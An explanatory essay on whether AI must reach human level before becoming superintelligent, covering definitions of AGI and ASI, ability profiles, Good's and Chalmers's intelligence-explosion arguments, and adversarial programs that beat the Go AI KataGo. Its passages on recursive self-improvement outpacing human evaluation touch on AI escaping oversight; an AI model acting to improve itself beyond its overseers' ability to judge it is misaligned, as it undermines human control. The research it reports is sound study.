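# Must AI reach human level before it surpasses us? General ability, selective design and commercial demand

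## What do "human-level", "general" and "superhuman" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad ability at about the level of a person. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds people in virtually all domains. Researchers disagree about which will come first and whether ASI depends on AGI. Some hold that AI must reach human level in every ability before it can surpass us. Others expect AI to become useful, and in many respects superhuman, while it still lacks some human abilities. If the second view is right, AI will match people in every ability only late, if ever, and which abilities it gains first will depend largely on what customers pay for.

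An AI system might prove theorems that few mathematicians could prove, yet fail at an office task that runs over several days, such as reconciling a company's accounts with a pile of invoices and chasing colleagues for the missing ones. Two people could agree on every fact about this system and still disagree about what to call it, because one is looking at the theorems and calls it superhuman, while the other wanted the accounts done and says it has not reached human level. The mathematical part of this example is close to current fact. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists among recent AI results a proof by OpenAI's systems about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in a form that a computer can check. The evidence for the office part is older. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) places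 TheAgentCompany, a 2024 test of office-type tasks for AI agents, among the areas where people keep an advantage, but that advantage may have shrunk since.

### Depth and breadth

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises, rates AI systems on two scales, how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A narrow or specialised system does one clearly defined task or a small set of related tasks, such as generating images or predicting a protein's folded shape. A general system covers a wide range of tasks, including learning new skills. The performance scale runs from "Emerging", equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, to "Superhuman", better than every person.

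The two scales are independent. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein program, is superhuman but narrow. A chatbot that gives passable answers about law, cooking and programming, but couldn't do a job in any of them, is general but much less capable than a skilled person. So "general" does not imply "human-level", and "superhuman" means little without a named task. Breadth also comes in degrees. In a 2025 scheme included in the same survey, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems by the number and variety of tasks they master, with all human cognitive tasks at the top.

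"Human-level" is harder to define. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a mathematical paper, points out that the phrase comes with no fixed comparison group, no standard set of tasks, no agreed way of combining abilities and no limit on the resources a system may use. The comparison group matters a great deal because people differ enormously in any given kind of thinking, as Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* stresses. Most adults cannot prove a research theorem or interpret between two languages, but some people do these things for a living. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that whoever claims human-level performance usually also picks the people and the tasks, and that a favourable choice can account for most of the result. Anyone using the term therefore needs to specify which people, which tasks and what resources they mean.

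### The ability profile

An ability profile lists a system's levels on many separate abilities, each compared with a human level, instead of giving a single verdict. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to draw one up. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (of speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then work out what percentage of those adults the system beats in each faculty.

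A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues illustrate these cases with invented systems because good tests do not yet exist for much of the list, including metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The theorem-prover would have an uneven profile, which many researchers call "jagged". It would be far above the human median in parts of reasoning and below it in planning or in remembering to do something later.

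An earlier paper, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), scored real models. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten abilities, each worth ten points out of a hundred, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from a century of test data. GPT-5, a leading OpenAI model of 2025, scored 57, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, seven for reasoning about novel problems, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have scored higher, but the example shows that a total can obscure large differences between abilities.

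The overall score depends on how the ten ability scores are combined. In a simple average, strength in one ability offsets weakness in another, so nine abilities at 100% and one at zero average 90%. The geometric mean of the same scores (multiply all ten and take the tenth root) is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines a range of averages, some of which are much more sensitive to weak scores than others. It gives the same GPT-5 profile 58% on the simple average and 24% on the combined measure. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a total can hide a serious weakness, since a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the profile along with the score.

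Tools and speed are hard to fit into any such profile. The score measures the model together with its software tools, which Burnell and colleagues liken to deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They ask that the human sample get the same tools. Speed matters because a system that fixes a programming fault in one minute is worth much more than one that takes six hours. It is also closely related to cost, which the common definitions treat in very different ways.

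### The main definitions side by side

OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, an ability that no employer pays for does not count. The charter does not specify which humans it means, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that it also leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Another OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work.

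Genewein and colleagues use AGI for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with "Competent AGI" in the Levels framework, but *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) reports that level as the 50th percentile of *skilled* adults. That is a far higher standard for many tasks. The median adult writes no software, for example, so matching the median programmer is much harder.

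Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar for ASI than most. The system must reliably outperform well-coordinated groups of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem, across virtually all tasks and domains, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues fix that date because people with better tools can do more, and people allowed any tool could build an ASI and use it to solve the problem. AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo do not qualify, since each is superhuman in only one domain. A system that matched experts in every domain but exceeded them in none would fall between the paper's definitions of AGI and ASI.

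The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of superintelligence in 2014. Hendrycks and colleagues give it as AI that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The definition compares AI with humans in general, not with large organisations, and sets no price or speed. Bostrom called the earlier stage "high-level machine intelligence". The essay *agi (disambiguation)*, a history of these terms, explains this as AI that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person.

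Whether an AI counts as human-level can depend on its cost. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies the future of AI, starts its reference page with AI that can do approximately everything a human can do, then asks whether a machine that did this for ten billion dollars a year would count. It would if the question is what such a machine might do, but not if the question is about jobs, because nobody would hire it. Grace (2015) put the stricter concept into her title, *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, and noted that the expensive version could arrive years before the affordable one. The words "at least" also matter. If skills develop at different rates, a machine that has just acquired the last human skill will already be far better than people at many of the others, so the first "human-level" machine by this definition would look very superhuman.

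| Definition | Which people | Which tasks | What cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | "Humans", unspecified | Most economically valuable work | Not stated |
| AGI in Genewein and colleagues | The median individual of today | Most cognitive tasks | Not stated |
| ASI in Genewein and colleagues | Groups of tens of thousands of experts | Virtually all tasks and domains | No price, but about a tenth of the time or less |
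| Bostrom's superintelligence | Humans in general | Virtually all domains of interest | Not stated |
| At least human level at human cost, from Grace | The person whom the machine could replace | The full set of human skills | No more than a person |

Suppose engineers fix the theorem-prover's trouble with office work and make it better than people at most paid jobs, but it still cannot judge whether a friend is joking. It would then meet the charter's definition but not Grace's, because it lacks one human skill, however little anyone would pay for it.

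### Three senses of "prerequisite"

The claim that human-level AI is a prerequisite for superintelligence can mean three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The claim that AI must reach human level before it surpasses us can be a claim about definitions. Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains. A system that does this also matches people in most domains, so it meets a "most tasks" definition of AGI too. Human level on most tasks is therefore a *necessary condition* for superintelligence, meaning that superintelligence is impossible without it. It is not a *sufficient condition*, one that guarantees the result, since a system can match people in most things and greatly exceed them in few. If AGI requires every human ability, however, superintelligence does not entail AGI. "Virtually all" allows exceptions, so a machine could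 in principle be superintelligent and still lack one ability that the strict definition of AGI requires.

A superintelligence must have human-level abilities, but it could have them without a separate system at only human level having existed first. Similarly, every thirty-storey building has a tenth floor, but a city can put up a thirty-storey building without first finishing a ten-storey one.

In the second, causal sense, a human-level system does something that brings about the superior one, most obviously by taking over the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Recursive AI" for a system that can run the whole cycle of AI research and development without human input and produce markedly better AI. They define it separately from AGI and note that some strategically important kinds of AI can arrive before or after AGI. Here again, human-level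 AI might be sufficient but not necessary, if it could set off the process but a specialised research system could too. Or it might be necessary but not sufficient, if the process required it but could still stall for lack of computer chips.

In the weakest sense, human-level AI just happens to come before superhuman AI. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo beat a leading Go professional in 2016, but no law required chess to come first, and nobody built AlphaGo out of the chess machine. One achievement can come before another only because it was easier or attracted more money.

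A single theorem-prover that surpasses people in mathematics but fails at office work is enough to show that superhuman mathematics does not require office skills. It does not show whether superintelligence requires broad human-level ability, because superintelligence means surpassing people at nearly everything, which the theorem-prover does not do.

### Which disagreements are about words

Some of the dispute over timing disappears once people state their definitions. Suppose that AI reaches human level on ten abilities in years 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 15, and keeps each ability once it has it. Someone who says that AGI requires most of the ten will date it to year 4, when the sixth ability arrives. Someone who requires all ten will date it to year 15. They differ by eleven years even though they agree on when each ability arrives. A definition that requires every ability dates AGI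 to the arrival of the slowest one, so it never gives an earlier date than a definition that requires most, and with uneven progress it usually gives a much later one. Raising the comparison from a typical adult to the best professional, or requiring that AI cost no more than a human, also pushes the date later. This is partly why one expert can say that AGI is here while another says it is decades away.

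The same choice affects whether superhuman AI or AGI comes first. If "superhuman" means better than every person at some task, then superhuman AI came before AGI on any of these definitions, as AlphaGo shows. If it means better than people at nearly everything, it cannot come before AI that matches them at most things. Two people may disagree about whether AI will "surpass us" first because one is thinking of theorems and the other of the whole range of human work.

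Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. One is how fast each ability will improve, and whether the slowest will ever reach human level. Another is how much a gap in one ability holds back the rest. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long, multi-step tasks, and one with poor social understanding to do badly at work that depends on dealing with people, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate such links. A third is whether AI can take over AI research while some of its abilities are still below human level. If that work turns out to require a human ability that AI lacks, AI may have to reach full human level first, however people define AGI.

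## Why might human-level AI have to come first?

The best-known argument that AI must reach human level first is about AI design, which people currently do. On this view, a machine that is worse than people at designing AI may save them time, but it cannot take AI further than they could have taken it themselves. If a machine designs AI better than people do, it can produce a successor that they could never have built, and that successor can do the same. AI must therefore reach human level before it can take over the design work that carries it past us.

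### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

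Good's definition is much broader than his argument requires. The machine he defines would also surpass people at diplomacy and literary criticism, but his argument depends only on its skill at designing machines.

Human-level AI hardly features in the argument either. B. V. Bowden, whom Good cites, said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it was easier to make a human brain by having a child. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought that doubling the cost might produce ultraintelligence. If he was right, anyone who could build a human-level machine would have a strong commercial reason to go on to build a more intelligent one.

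Good had another reason to expect AI to resemble the human mind before surpassing it. He believed that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both, and that the machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Ultraintelligent machines would then design the later ones, on principles he did not try to guess. He was right that neural networks would matter, but a machine can share some of the brain's mechanism without sharing our profile of abilities. Today's language models are large neural networks, and their profiles are very different from a person's.

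Good also thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but we can infer little from that about what such a machine would do.

### Chalmers's three premises

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails. He distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

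1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

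Chalmers supports premise 1 with arguments from the brain and from evolution. The brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument does not depend on whether the machine would be conscious.

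Premise 2 depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since, as he notes, better sex does not lead to more intelligent children. Brain simulation has a similar limit, because a more accurate simulation only reproduces the same person more faithfully. It could still help indirectly, for instance if simulated researchers ran on very fast computers. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution do look extendible, because engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm that already works. Chalmers doubts two possible objections, that human intelligence happens to lie at a ceiling and that the most intelligent thing people can create happens to be their equal.

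In this step, people find a method that reaches human level and then improve it. Premise 2 doesn't require the human-level system to help, so it makes human-level AI a milestone on the way to AI+ but not a cause of it. The premise also doesn't guarantee that anyone will see the milestone. If a developer improves its method in large steps, one system may fall short of human level and the next may exceed it.

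Premise 3, in which machines take over the design work, rests on Good's reasoning. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator, so it should be able to create a system that exceeds it by at least as large a margin, and that system should be able to do the same. This depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. With a steady gain of 10% per generation, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if each gain is half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point.

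Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He still finds the thesis plausible, because small differences in people's design ability seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. This is weak evidence about whether returns diminish above the human range.

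### An ability that amplifies itself

The three levels assume that every system can be placed on a single scale, which is doubtful when a system's abilities are uneven. The paper defines AI, AI+ and AI++, though a critic who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that he would not define them. Even with those definitions, a system that proves theorems better than anyone but cannot reconcile a set of accounts has no clear place on the scale. Chalmers anticipates this problem and offers a more abstract version of the argument that does not rely on the notion of intelligence.

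This version uses two abilities, G and H. A system with more G can create systems with at least proportionally more G. H is an ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and a large enough increase in G always increases H. Chalmers suggests programming as a candidate for G. Suppose people can write a program that is 1.1 times as good at programming as they are. That program can then create one at least 1.1 times as good as the best they could create, which is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times the human level. The next generation reaches at least 1.331 times the human level, and after *n* generations the level is at least 1.1ⁿ. H may grow more slowly than G. In one of Chalmers's illustrations, a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, which at 10% per generation takes 73 generations, instead of the 49 needed if H grew as fast as G.

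The argument no longer requires full human parity, because the first program has to be better than people only at G and can be worse at everything else. Other abilities don't have to increase with G in the same system, since a system with a great deal of G might build another system that has them. For example, a superb programmer with no social sense could in principle write a program that understands jokes. Chalmers also points out that the process could in principle begin with a system whose overall intelligence is far below ours, so long as it could improve itself or design a better successor. He admits that such systems may not exist. His example is the Gödel machine, a theoretical self-improving program that nobody had implemented.

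The dispute then moves to what G contains. Chalmers allows that two abilities may amplify only jointly, so that progress depends on high levels of both. Suppose that designing AI takes programming, planning over many months, judgment about which experiments are worth running, and the ability to persuade colleagues to give up their computer time. G then includes all of these abilities, and a system weak in one of them may stall. The more human abilities G includes, the closer the abstract version comes to requiring human parity.

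Human cognitive abilities tend to go together, so someone who is very good at designing software is usually competent at much else. Chalmers warns that the same correlations may not hold in machines, so experience with people is a poor guide to what abilities an AI will combine.

### Four pathways from AGI to ASI

Genewein and colleagues keep the traditional order, in which AGI, at about the median human level, comes before ASI. They describe four pathways from AGI to ASI, which may run in parallel and speed one another up.

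One route is scaling, which means using larger models, more data and more computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective" computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. Each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware rises 2.5-fold and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Multiplied together, these give 11.25. It is uncertain how much each increase improves ability. Researchers might also find a new paradigm, such as a completely different architecture or training procedure, though nobody can forecast when. Collectives of AGI agents might solve problems that no single agent could, much as a research institute does. The last route is recursive improvement, in which AI systems help produce better AI systems by writing better code, generating better training data or dividing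 up the work more efficiently.

AGI matters more to some of these than to others. People can add computing power or invent a new paradigm whether or not a human-level system exists. Genewein and colleagues also note that weak forms of recursive improvement are under way with systems they do not regard as AGI.

Human-level AI makes the biggest difference once its owner can copy it. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. If a machine could do a researcher's job, its owner could run 20 times as many copies within hours by diverting computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. The copies could also run faster than people and share what they learn. Even if no single system surpassed human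 level, enough fast copies working together might amount to ASI.

This is a strong argument that human-level AI could be sufficient for superintelligence, given enough computers, but it does not show that human-level AI is necessary. Waiting for experiments to finish would also limit the copies, and somebody would still have to tell good work from bad. Genewein and colleagues warn that improvement may stall if evaluation cannot keep up, especially once systems exceed the people who judge them.

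They also expect, as Grace did, that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, since current systems fall short mainly in generality. If so, AI will have come part of the way from AGI to ASI before AGI arrives. Each ability would still reach human level before surpassing it, but the system as a whole would never be roughly our equal.

### How long do machines stay within the human range?

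Human level is a wide range, from beginners to the best in the world. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, used board games to see how long machines take to cross it. Chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The chart of this progress that Grace reproduces apparently dates from before 1993, so its last part is a projection, but she judges it about right. Backgammon took about two decades. Machine translation and automated driving also seemed to be moving through the human range gradually. The clear cases where machines crossed the range in years rather than decades were easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic.

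Grace gives a reason why general AI might cross the range of human ability faster than chess programs did. Chess players' Elo ratings are based on their results against one another, and chess programs gain only 30 to 60 points from each doubling of hardware. Her very rough estimate for human brains is 300 points for each doubling in size. If 2,000 points separate a beginner from a champion, a chess program would need between 33 and 67 doublings to cover the distance through better hardware alone, while a system that scaled as brains seem to would need about seven. The brain estimate rests on correlations that Grace herself calls problematic, so it shows only that chess may be a misleading guide to the speed of general AI.

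AI seems to be improving faster at mathematics than it did at chess. Genewein and colleagues list FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test from 2024, among the tests on which AI models are quickly approaching human level. This suggests that AI will cross the range of human ability in mathematics in years rather than decades, but the comparison with chess is rough, because a score on a set of very hard problems does not place a system on a scale from beginner to expert the way a chess rating does.

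A single AI system can cross the range of human ability faster than the field that produced it. In 2017, AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, went from random moves to superhuman chess within a day of training. It must have passed through the level of a club player along the way, but nobody needed to build a separate club-level product first.

If machines cross the human range as slowly in most abilities as they did in chess, they will spend decades better than some people and worse than others, long enough for customers to buy them and rivals to copy them. A slow crossing would also delay Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers's "AI" need only match an average human, who cannot design AI systems, so Grace expects general AI to take some time to get from minimum-wage work to AI research. If the crossing takes only a year or two, the human-level stage may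 end before anyone has built much on it. If machines cross the range quickly in some abilities and slowly in others, as chess and mathematics suggest, a machine may never be within the human range in all of them at once.

To surpass us through its own research, AI must first match good researchers in the abilities needed to design AI better than people do. This condition applies only to that route, since people might take AI past human level themselves by improving their methods. To show that AI must match us in everything first, someone would have to show that AI research draws on every human ability, or that machines cannot acquire the necessary abilities without the rest. Neither Good nor Chalmers tries to show this. AI research obviously requires programming and probably doesn't require a sense of humour. It is much less clear how far a machine could get without being able to plan a project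 that lasts months or recognise when a promising result is just luck. Settling that requires evidence about what AI researchers actually do.

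## Can a machine surpass people without first matching them in everything?

Good and Chalmers leave open whether a machine could surpass people while some of its abilities remain below ours. The simplest argument that it could is that abilities that start from different levels will probably reach human level at different times, and the last may get there long after the first, or never.

### A worked example

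The numbers in this example are invented. A machine has five abilities, each scored so that a typical adult gets 1, and all five scores double every year.

| Ability | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Writing | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Planning | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Social judgment | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

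The machine first matches people in everything after four years, when its memory reaches human level. By then its other abilities are between 4 and 128 times ours, which is the lopsided outcome Grace described.

Now suppose memory stops improving in year 2, at a quarter of human level, while the rest keep doubling. By year 10 the other four abilities are at 8,192, 1,024, 512 and 256 times human level. The machine is far beyond us in everything except memory, but it never reaches human parity.

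Averaging the abilities gives a much earlier date for human-level AI. The simple average of the five starting levels is already 1.96, almost twice human level. The geometric mean starts at 0.57 and passes 1 after about ten months, when three of the five abilities are still below human level.

The example assumes that abilities come in comparable units, which they don't. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* illustrates this with a mathematics test, on which someone who scores 6 out of 10 is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4. "128 times human level" therefore has no literal meaning for most abilities. This doesn't affect the argument, which depends only on whether and when each ability passes human level.

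The example also assumes that all the abilities grow at the same steady rate. If memory quadrupled every year, it would reach human level after two years, at the same time as social judgment. But no growth rate could make the machine our equal in all five abilities at once, because its mathematics starts above human level.

The most doubtful assumption is that a weak ability does not hold back the others. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its worst parts, and point out that complex tasks rarely draw on only one ability. Understanding a film, for instance, takes hearing, vision and working memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* notes that a person with an extreme deficiency in one area usually has trouble functioning in general. If machines are like this, one whose memory has stopped improving could not keep doubling its social judgment for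 ten years unless it found a way to do without the memory.

### Reaching a goal by other means

Machines can often surpass people by substitution, which means reaching a goal with different abilities from the ones people use. A chess grandmaster examines few positions and relies on a trained sense of which ones matter. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, did not need to match his judgment because it examined vast numbers of positions.

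Language models also use substitutes for abilities they lack. A model that cannot store new memories can still work on a large program if its user puts the whole program into its context window, the text the model can take in at one time. A model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up with a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of general ability. Long contexts require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. Search retrieves facts from a database but does not give the model a record of what it has done and learned.

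Whether a substitute for a human ability counts as the real thing depends on the purpose. A context window should not count as long-term memory when judging whether a machine has a humanlike mind, but the distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants a bug fixed. A machine can therefore surpass people at a task while lacking a human ability, but only in the cases its substitute covers.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect machines that work differently from us to fail in different places. Their example is image recognition, where researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet a program that identified the original correctly misidentifies the altered version. They cite experiments suggesting that the program responds consistently to real features of the image that people cannot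 see. They compare this to flight, which evolved separately in several lineages, with different equipment and weaknesses.

### How superhuman Go programs lost to a simple strategy

KataGo, a free Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is much stronger than the best human players. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and, when looking ahead, used KataGo's neural network to predict its replies. It had no access to the network's internal settings, and during a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

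The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that blocked this trick and trained again. The second adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without look-ahead search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original version using 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting at which KataGo is well beyond the best professionals. Even with ten million steps per move, which would take over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

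In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would almost never let a human professional lose to anyone.

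The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs who would lose to KataGo. No single scale of Go strength can therefore rank all of these players.

More training reduced the weakness but did not remove it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. A new adversary still won 56% of games against the version of May 2024, which searched 65,536 steps per move.
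- Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of games when the defender used 512 steps.
- They built a professional-level program on a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. It also lost to ring attacks.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs lack the ability to recognise these ring shapes, even after training on many examples, although amateurs learn it easily. They suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would create.

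KataGo surpassed every professional Go player without being able to judge whether a ring of stones is safe, a skill that seems necessary for playing well. A machine's abilities can thus be uneven even within a single game, and enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for years without discovering this gap. However, KataGo is superhuman only against opponents who play normally. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the experiments do not show that every superhuman system has a similar flaw.

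### Why human difficulty is a poor guide

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He explained this, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Seeing and moving feel easy to us because they evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and takes effort. An engineer building perception from nothing lacks that head start.

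The paradox explains why machines do not acquire abilities in the same order as children, but it does not reliably predict which gaps remain. Speech recognition is a perceptual skill, yet GPT-5 got full marks for it in the ten-ability test of Hendrycks and colleagues. They find that models do best where training data is abundant, and the abundance of text may explain current strengths in writing and mathematics better than evolution does.

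The term "jagged frontier" became popular through an experiment with management consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) describes how 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4, performed a range of tasks. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. On another task, chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. Both kinds of task were ordinary consulting work, so the consultants could not use a task's difficulty for people to predict whether the model would help or mislead them. The study dates from 2023 and does not show which tasks current models do well.

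### The profile of recent systems

The ten-ability test gives a fuller picture. Besides GPT-5, Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about novel problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
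| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Seven of the ten abilities improved in two years. Neither model got any credit for storing memories, which the test checks by asking, for example, for an address the user mentioned earlier that day. Both also got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts, which is why the retrieval score stayed at 4.

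The test caps scores at the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult, so a model that far exceeds people in mathematics gets the same ten points as one that just matches them. The table therefore understates how uneven the models' abilities are. It is also out of date. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the test's website, although several generations had followed.

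AI systems' scores still varied widely with the kind of work in 2026. They solve nearly all of Tier 4, the hardest level of the FrontierMath test, so its scores no longer distinguish the best systems. In MirrorCode, a test that the research group Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, AI can work alone for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long. The best model had scored 56% by July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

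This gap shows that AI can master very hard mathematics without mastering long programming projects. It does not show that AI is below human level at those projects, because few programmers could rebuild such a program alone in the same time, so 56% may be well above what a typical person would achieve.

### Do all abilities rise together?

The main evidence against the argument from uneven profiles is that AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) by rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs of tests, 0.79 for pairs from the same category and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Psychologists find a similar pattern in people and summarise it with a general factor, *g*. If machines have such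 a factor, improving it should improve their weak abilities as well as their strong ones.

The pattern looks even stronger in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which analyzes 19 models' scores on the same five benchmarks. A single factor, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation among models, accounted for 90% of that variation, compared with the 40–60% typically found in human test batteries. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, with 591 models and 12 tests, found about 66%.

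Part of the correlation between benchmark scores comes from comparing old models with new ones. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI points out, so a sample that spans several years will show high correlations even if models of the same age have different strengths. According to Krakauer, scores might also rise together without any shared ability because companies train their models on overlapping data and optimise them for well-known benchmarks.

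Krakauer divided the models by release date and found a weaker general factor among the newer ones. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The reasoning models excelled at problems that need a long search for the answer, but did less well on tests of broad recall. The later group contains just four models, so this evidence is only suggestive. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found a second, much smaller factor, which was only borderline significant, and named it after Anthropic's Claude models. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks as agents but weaker at vision and perhaps mathematics.

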